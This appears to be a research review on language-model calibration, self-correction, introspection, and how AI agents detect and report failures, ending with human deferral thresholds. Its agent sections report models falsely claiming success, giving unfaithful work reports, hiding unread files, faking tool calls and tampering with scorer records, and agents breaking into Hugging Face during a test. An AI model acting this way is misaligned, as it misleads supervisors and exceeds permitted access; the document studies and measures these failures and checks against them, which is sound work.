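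A model rewarded for calibration can also learn to lower its confidence on all its answers without learning which ones are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes this in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, fewer than 5% of its responses stated confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. During training with the combined reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using the same few high values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

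The model rarely stated low confidence, so reinforcement learning had too few chances to reward it. *CALIBER* reports a similar problem with the confidence a model states before reasoning, which collapsed to a few values unless it was trained alone first.

To widen the range beforehand, the researchers working with Qwen3-8B sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence. The target is halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 80% for a right one and 30% for a wrong one. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns its reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

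With the combined reward, this preparation reduced calibration error on mathematics from 14.5% to 8.6% and raised AUROC from 82.4% to 86.3%. The problem was less severe than the training curves suggest, since even without the preparation the reward had raised AUROC well above the untrained model's 71.9%. On general questions outside mathematics, the preparation cut calibration error from 31.2% to 18.2% but raised AUROC only from 69.4% to 71.3%.

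## Can a language model find and fix its own mistakes?

A user who sees a low confidence score knows that an answer may be wrong, but a person or a model still has to find and fix the error. Language models are generally better at fixing errors than at finding them. Early models often made their answers worse when asked to review them without new information. Reasoning models do better while working on a problem, but their finished answers can still contain errors they missed.

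### Finding an error and fixing it

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities: detecting that an answer contains an error, locating it, and correcting it. A model can have one without the others. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models could correct a reasoning error if someone told them where it was, but could not find it themselves.

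A model can have a low correction rate without being bad at checking. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that strong models make few simple errors, so the ones they do make are harder to fix.

### Reviewing an answer without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. In one version, the models worked unaided. In the other, the researchers stopped the process as soon as a model's answer matched the correct one.

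| Model and questions | First answer | After two unaided reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

In every test, accuracy fell when the models reviewed their own answers unaided. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also found that earlier reports of successful self-correction had depended on knowing the correct answers.

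Self-review is especially risky for an accurate model, because most of the answers it could change are already right. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 mathematics questions correctly. A review that fixed all nine errors but made 5% of the right answers wrong would still lower its score slightly.

The last column of the table overstates how much outside evidence can help. A process that stops at the first right answer can never change it to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question even random guessing improves once a wrong choice is ruled out. In practice, the evidence is more likely to be a calculator's result or the output of a program. Chen and colleagues note that when models correct themselves without special training, they usually rely on such outside evidence. People also find many of their errors through an unexpected result.

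When a language model has no outside evidence to check an answer against, answering the question again several times can help more than reviewing the answer. Huang and colleagues took nine answers from GPT-3.5 to each mathematics question and chose the most common one, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. Accuracy reached only 83.0% when copies of the model debated their answers, also producing nine responses.

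### The self-correction blind spot

A model might leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the ability to recognise the error, or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model succeeds if it ends with the right answer.

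The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which another model inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{error in the model's own answer})}{P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 30% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 62.5%. A model that corrects both at the same rate has a blind spot of zero.

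The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, it was 41.4%:

| Questions | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in its own answer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected nearly every trivial error that came from a user, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its failures to correct the same errors in its own answers.

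The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many errors a model corrects overall. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had a blind spot of 88.9% on the harder mathematics. It corrected 18.1% of the errors in users' messages and 2.0% of those in its own answers, so even without the blind spot it would leave most errors uncorrected.

### "Wait" and the training examples

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. On school mathematics, the 14 models' average correction rate rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they achieved on users' errors. "But" and "However" helped less.

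Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. These are mostly polished answers, and a model trained only on polished answers has little practice in correcting what it has just written. In the collections of these examples that Tsui checked, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170.

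To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics even though more than 98% of the examples came from other subjects, so it seems to have learned a habit of correction that applies across subjects. The 76.0% slightly overstates the benefit, because part of the reduction came from the model becoming worse at correcting some users' errors. On school mathematics, its correction rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for its own errors but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for users' errors.

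Every problem in these tests contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Abandoning right answers was the main harm in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### What reasoning models changed

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. A model can therefore make a mistake, fix it and still earn the full reward, so training can strengthen the habit of correction. Reasoning models in Tsui's tests had a small blind spot. In some cases it was negative, meaning that the models corrected more errors in their own answers than in users' messages.

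A model can also learn to correct its mistakes by imitation. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned from 600,000 examples of reasoning that included corrections. On school mathematics, it corrected 91.6% of the errors in its own answers and 88.9% of those in users' messages.

Much of the ability to correct mistakes seems to exist before a model learns to reason at length. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, corrected 56.7% of the errors in its own answers. Adding the word "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it.

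These gains come from a model catching errors before it finishes answering. Its answers become more accurate, but users see only the errors it missed, and those may look as convincing as before.

### Errors that models really make

How often a model corrects inserted errors is a poor measure of how often it could catch its own, since few models would write that 1 + 1 is 3 unprompted. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as though a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the set of questions.

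Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, because another prompt might have revealed more. But the blind spot still seems to explain only a minority of natural errors in small models. The models also failed to correct most of these errors when the errors appeared to come from someone else. All three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

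### Competing explanations of the blind spot

Chen and colleagues argue that the blind spot comes largely from labels. Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. The researchers inserted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and told the model to audit its work. They then repeated the test with the same statement labeled as coming from outside the model.

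The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of them, the best outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o's rejection rate on mathematics, for example, rose from 40% to 90%. Repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning barely helped in the one case where the researchers tried it, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

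The outside labels made little difference to whether the final answer was right. Models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the wrong step. In Tsui's results, by contrast, moving the error changed many final answers. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues told the model to audit its work in every condition, while Tsui did not. Chen and colleagues also used only problems on which the model had failed to reject the error unprompted, so their figures don't show how common this failure is.

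Tsui found further evidence for the role of labels in the internal activity of two small models. For each, Tsui measured the average difference in activity between errors labelled as the model's own and errors labelled as the user's. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed its own errors raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in this direction, so it probably works differently.

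Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose instead that errors grow as they pass through a model's internal states. Writing a wrong word changes the internal state, and each later step can shrink or enlarge that change. Their measure of the combined effect is $\rho$, the spectral radius of the matrix that converts an early change into a later one. If $\rho$ is below 1, the disturbance fades and the model can correct the error. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, it persists and the model has a blind spot. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to work if the relative size of its effect on the internal state exceeds

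$$\kappa^* = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory has serious problems. Their theorem states that the effect must be larger than $\kappa^*$, but the proof shows that it must be smaller. They also explain the success of "Wait" using $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. They report a baseline blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but the rates they list for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. The evidence for labels and training examples is much stronger.

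### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model can check its answer by rereading the text, as any other reader could. It might also be able to use its own internal activity, which could reveal errors that don't show in the text. Researchers call this privileged access.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models for introspective awareness by inserting concepts into their internal activity. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to name the right concept and report an injected thought before mentioning the word, so that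 it could not have noticed the injection by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. The test told the model what to look for. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the injection.

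Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to how a person catches a slip. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the forced answer, it more often answered that the word was intentional, and sometimes gave a made-up reason. Inserting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with a trace of what it was about to write, which helps detect slips but not confident false beliefs.

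### Detecting a disturbance without reporting it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines the same ability in open models. A version of Gemma 3 27B with only pretraining reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Post-training can also suppress these reports, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal pattern behind refusals from the post-trained Gemma model raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Scored as a yes-or-no signal, its AUROC improved from about 0.55 to 0.78. So models can register a disturbance more often than they report it.

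It is less clear what models detect when researchers inject a concept by directly altering their internal activity. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often named the wrong concept when they detected an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt pushed a model toward a concept but nobody directly altered its activity. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues infer that the models detect something unusual without recognising that it happened inside them.

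A general sense that something is unusual could still help a model catch errors, but it would have the same limits as any anomaly score, because a wrong answer can come from ordinary internal activity.

### Inferring a self-report from the text

A model's report about itself can also be accurate without access to its internal states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature was high or low. Other models make the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone. If the first model has access to information about itself that the others lack, its judgements should be more accurate than theirs.

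According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models' reports followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting, and the models had no advantage when judging their own sentences. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models.

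Other evidence suggests that language models have some privileged access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers who train a language model to interpret another's internal activity usually get better results when they start from a copy of the model they are studying. But both results could reflect stored knowledge or shared structure, and neither shows that a model monitors itself as it answers.

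OpenAI has worked on training models to confess their shortfalls after they answer. A model could notice that it had ignored an instruction by rereading its answer, but a different model could notice that too. Rereading would not reveal that a birthday was invented. To confess to that reliably without looking up the date, a model would need some internal trace of doubt and would have to use it in its report.

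## Do AI agents notice when a task has failed?

AI agents usually notice a failed step if a tool returns an error message, but they often miss it if the tool returns a plausible but wrong result. They also overestimate their chances of success and sometimes claim to have finished work they didn't finish. Checking an agent's work against independent evidence catches more of these failures than asking the agent to judge it.

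### Why agents change the problem

An agent uses the result of each step to choose the next one, so an unnoticed early error can affect everything after it. Even if each step had just a 1% independent chance of an unnoticed error, 63% of 100-step tasks would contain at least one.

In an example from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent had to add up revenue across all the rows of a dataset. Its tool returned only half the rows, with no error message, and the agent reported their total, $32,000, instead of the correct $48,750. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because the sum was correct for the rows the agent had.

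A supervisor may not see that a task has failed, because developers often give a coding agent a task and come back later to read its report. Another agent may also rely on that report to continue the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested an older version of the service, and the new version had not started.

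The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies. In a separate set of cases, where the agent admitted a claim was wrong after the user challenged it, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

### Loud and quiet tool faults

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan tested how agents react when a tool malfunctions. Six models worked on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, a program placed between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults. In the three loud faults, the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter whose name had changed, and the agent received an error message. In the quiet fault, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item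 missing.

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. Treating each report as a yes-or-no signal gives an AUROC of about 0.82 for loud faults and 0.66 for quiet ones. Niessen and colleagues' volunteers scored about 0.84 when judging their own errors, though on a very different task.

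The agents detected the three loud faults at rates within a percentage point of each other, even though each fault required a different response. They therefore seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, for example that a car can't hold more fuel than its tank allows.

Asking agents to check whether each result was what they expected did not help. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this after every tool call, and their detection rate for quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

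Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the two groups recovered from faults about equally often. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the difference in noticing was clearest in one family, Qwen.

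Quiet faults rarely changed what the agents did to their environment. After a quiet fault, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3% when Kraishan ran the task twice without a fault. But this measure covers only stored data, so it misses a wrong number that the agent only passes on to the user. The measure of detection is also uncertain, because a language model classified each agent's text by whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model's labels matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

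### How partial data become false answers

Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answers instead. They ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with faults in files, databases and web requests. The agents gave a correct answer in 45.6% of runs, reported the failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The outcome depended heavily on what the tool returned:

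| Fault | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

To confirm that the content of the tool's response mattered, the researchers introduced a fault at the same point in each task and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable.

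When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, which gave them little chance to discover the problem. Telling them never to invent data reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent can't follow that instruction if it hasn't noticed the missing data.

Some written reasoning did help. False answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing any reasoning first. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, since a brief note before each action may help an agent spot incomplete data, while a longer reasoning phase may add little more.

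Agents can also notice a problem and answer anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers 15 real web services that can return a success code with the wrong data. When software attached a warning to a suspect result, many agents mentioned the warning and stated lower confidence, but by default they still gave a number, and 70.1% of their answers were wrong. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the share of wrong answers to 18.2%.

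### False success

False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task that it did not complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by eight models. An automatic database check determined whether each task had succeeded.

| Type of customer service | Conversations | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all conversations |
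|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem had been fixed. This may have stopped agents from claiming success too early, but the evidence is weak. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, it had 15 cases of false success, and its tasks differed from the others in many ways. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

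The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, and in its written reasoning it often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The labels were based on text patterns. A failed conversation counted as false success if the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". About a fifth of failures didn't clearly fit either category. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200, but the sample excluded the unclear cases.

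In a second set of tasks, the agents recorded success or failure in a database, so identifying their claims did not require text patterns. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs, excluding runs in which they stopped without recording anything. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o.

### Can another model judge the work?

Operators often ask a second language model to read the record of an agent's work and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts, and the best result was an AUROC of 0.640 for separating false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not improve on that. The judges seemed to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, since they were more likely to doubt an agent that admitted failure than one that falsely claimed success.

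A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It had an advantage because the false successes all contained phrases about completion, which was how Advani had identified them, while the real successes did not have to. Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases hardly changed the result, so those phrases alone don't explain it. The classifier also depended on the vocabulary of each domain. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged about 0.70.

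Advani also compared how many false successes each method would catch if people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious. The classifier caught 72% and the best judge 13%, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test conversations and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of the conversations.

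Newer models can be much better judges if they have specific instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work reports from real programming sessions, along with records of what the agents had done. It caught 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when they simply asked it to find them. They then built FaithDetector, a checker that uses the same model but compares each claim with the records and looks for known kinds of error, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels could share errors with the checker, so the true figures may be lower.

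### Agents' forecasts of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. These copies could read the code but not run it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
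| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast after reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The forecasts made after review were too high and nearly useless for finding failures, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The forecasts made before any work began did slightly better in all three cases, although they used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The models were also overconfident about work by other models, so the self-correction blind spot can't fully explain their overconfidence.

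Falling confidence during the work was no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly further on tasks that the agent went on to solve. Stopping every run in which confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failed ones.

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs brought their forecasts closer to the true success rates. In one case, an agent added a missing field to a library catalogue's search settings, but the fix failed. In an ordinary review, the fix was given an 85% chance of success. The reviewer asked to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

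For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts about equally for successful and failed work, by 11 and 12 percentage points respectively. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the forecasts became no better at identifying failures. Rescaling the original forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.01, so looking for bugs had no advantage over rescaling. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for failed work than for successful work, as they should after a useful review, but neither difference was statistically significant.

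Kaddour and colleagues relied on prompts, but researchers are also trying to train agents to forecast better. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent states at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. It predicts the final outcome because a task can have many valid solutions, which makes it hard to define a correct step. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead estimates a coding agent's chance of success from its internal activity.

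### Reporting a failure that the agent can see

Even when an agent has a record that a tool failed, it may not report the failure faithfully. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented requests, each with a record of a tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. The models answered under three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 responses.

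| Instructions | False success | Invented details | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The four fields worked well for every model. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false success fell from 34.0% to zero, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 25.0% to 2.0%. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording and the format together, so they can't tell which made the difference.

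The 22.8% rate is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests. Among the first three models tested, the false success rate reached 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice between answers, but was close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent or mentioned an expected answer. Each kind of request made up a fifth of the tasks, so nearly all the remaining cases must have come from prompts that pressed the model to conceal the failure. These models therefore reported visible failures faithfully unless the user pushed them not to.

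Every task in the study contained a failure, so the study didn't test whether the four fields would make an agent doubt work that had succeeded. The researchers did not report whether a second person would have scored the responses the same way.

### Results from newer models

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on long tasks without breaking any tools. The agents had to review collections of files, for example in a security audit. The researchers used records of each agent's actions to see which files it had read.

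In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files. This rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the reader.

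The rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but did not test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

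One of the same models did much better in a test by Anthropic. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's published results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions 65.2% of the time, while the newer Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Yet Fable 5 gave a misleading report on 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. One likely reason for the difference is that the record an agent summarises includes failed tests but no trace of files it never opened.

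In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), agents ended each message to a telecom customer by stating how far the task had progressed, and the study compared these statements with the actual state of the task. Some software uses such statements to decide when to stop an agent. In one run, an agent declared that it was done when the customer's connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. The newest models can also be too cautious.

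Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, were right in only 6% to 12% of their reports midway through a task, mostly because they named a stage that had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right in every midway report once the researchers corrected for a formatting problem. After the task was complete, it was right in only 48.1% of its reports, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. Whether a new model claims too much or too little therefore depends on the task and on what it has to report.

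### What an outside check adds

Asking an agent to be careful does little when a failure leaves no visible sign, because the agent has nothing to respond to. A check that uses other evidence can do more. Kaynar and colleagues had a second, stronger model monitor their agents and a program check the final answers. The program rejected an answer if none of its main values appeared in any tool's output, and it recalculated simple totals and averages. The agent could then revise its answer once. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version asked a model whether each answer was invented, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

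The check was much less useful with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows passes because it comes from the tool's output. Catching the error would take other evidence, such as the number of rows the table should contain. For web services, the documentation can provide such evidence. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a check against each service's published parameters reduced wrong answers to 21.0%, nearly as low as with the prompt that allowed agents to decline.

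A second model's opinion is less useful without new evidence. In 87% of cases, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed before work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Adding more agents did not prevent misleading reports either. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents, the agents read more of the files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. A program that lists the files an agent opened would have exposed every gap in those reviews.

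Such a program depends on an accurate record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that some agents expected the scorer to read their records and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Supervisors therefore need records that the agent can't change.

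## How do deployed systems decide which cases to send to a person?

An outside check on an AI system can pass a doubtful case to a person instead of letting the system decide it. Engineers call this deferral. Most systems that defer do so when a confidence score falls below a threshold. This reduces errors only if the score tends to be low when the model is wrong and the person does better than the model on the deferred cases. In breast screening, a randomised trial and live use suggest that both conditions can hold, although in the largest studies at least one radiologist still read every scan.

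### Setting the threshold

Deferral has four steps:

1. The system gives each case a score, such as the model's highest probability or the agreement among repeated answers.
2. Engineers choose a threshold, using cases that the model did not train on and whose right answers they know.
3. In use, the system decides the cases above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.
4. Engineers keep checking some of the system's decisions against the right answers, and move the threshold if the error rate has changed.

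Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* that a threshold chosen on the training data will look better than it is, because a model makes fewer errors on examples it has trained on. They also note that AUROC doesn't indicate which threshold to use, because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

### Coverage and selective risk

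Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in case $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the system decides every case with a confidence of at least $t$, then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t], \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}$$

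Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself. If the confidence score separates correct decisions from errors well, raising the threshold also lowers selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Neither measure includes the errors people make on the cases sent to them.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The 200 cases with the lowest confidence contain 60 of the errors. If those 200 go to a person, the model decides the other 800 (80% coverage) and gets 40 of them wrong (a selective risk of 5%). The person fixes 70% of the 60 errors, which leaves 18, and wrongly changes 5% of the 140 correct answers, which adds 7. The total falls from 100 errors to 40 + 18 + 7 = 65.

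Deferring 200 cases at random would help much less. They would include about 20 errors and 180 correct answers. The person would fix 14 of the errors but wrongly change 9 of the correct answers, so the total would be 95 errors.

The table extends the example, assuming that the 400 least confident cases contain 80 errors and that the person's rates stay the same:

| Cases sent to the person | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors left by the model | Errors left by the person | Total errors |
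|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| 400 | 60% | 3.3% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0% | – | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Sending 400 cases instead of 200 doubles the person's work and removes only five more errors. Sending all 1,000 increases the total number of errors because, in the cases where the model was confident, the person spoils more right answers than they correct wrong ones. At these rates, sending a case to the person reduces errors on average only if the model's chance of being wrong is above 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. If the confidence score is calibrated, engineers can therefore send every case with a confidence below 93.3%.

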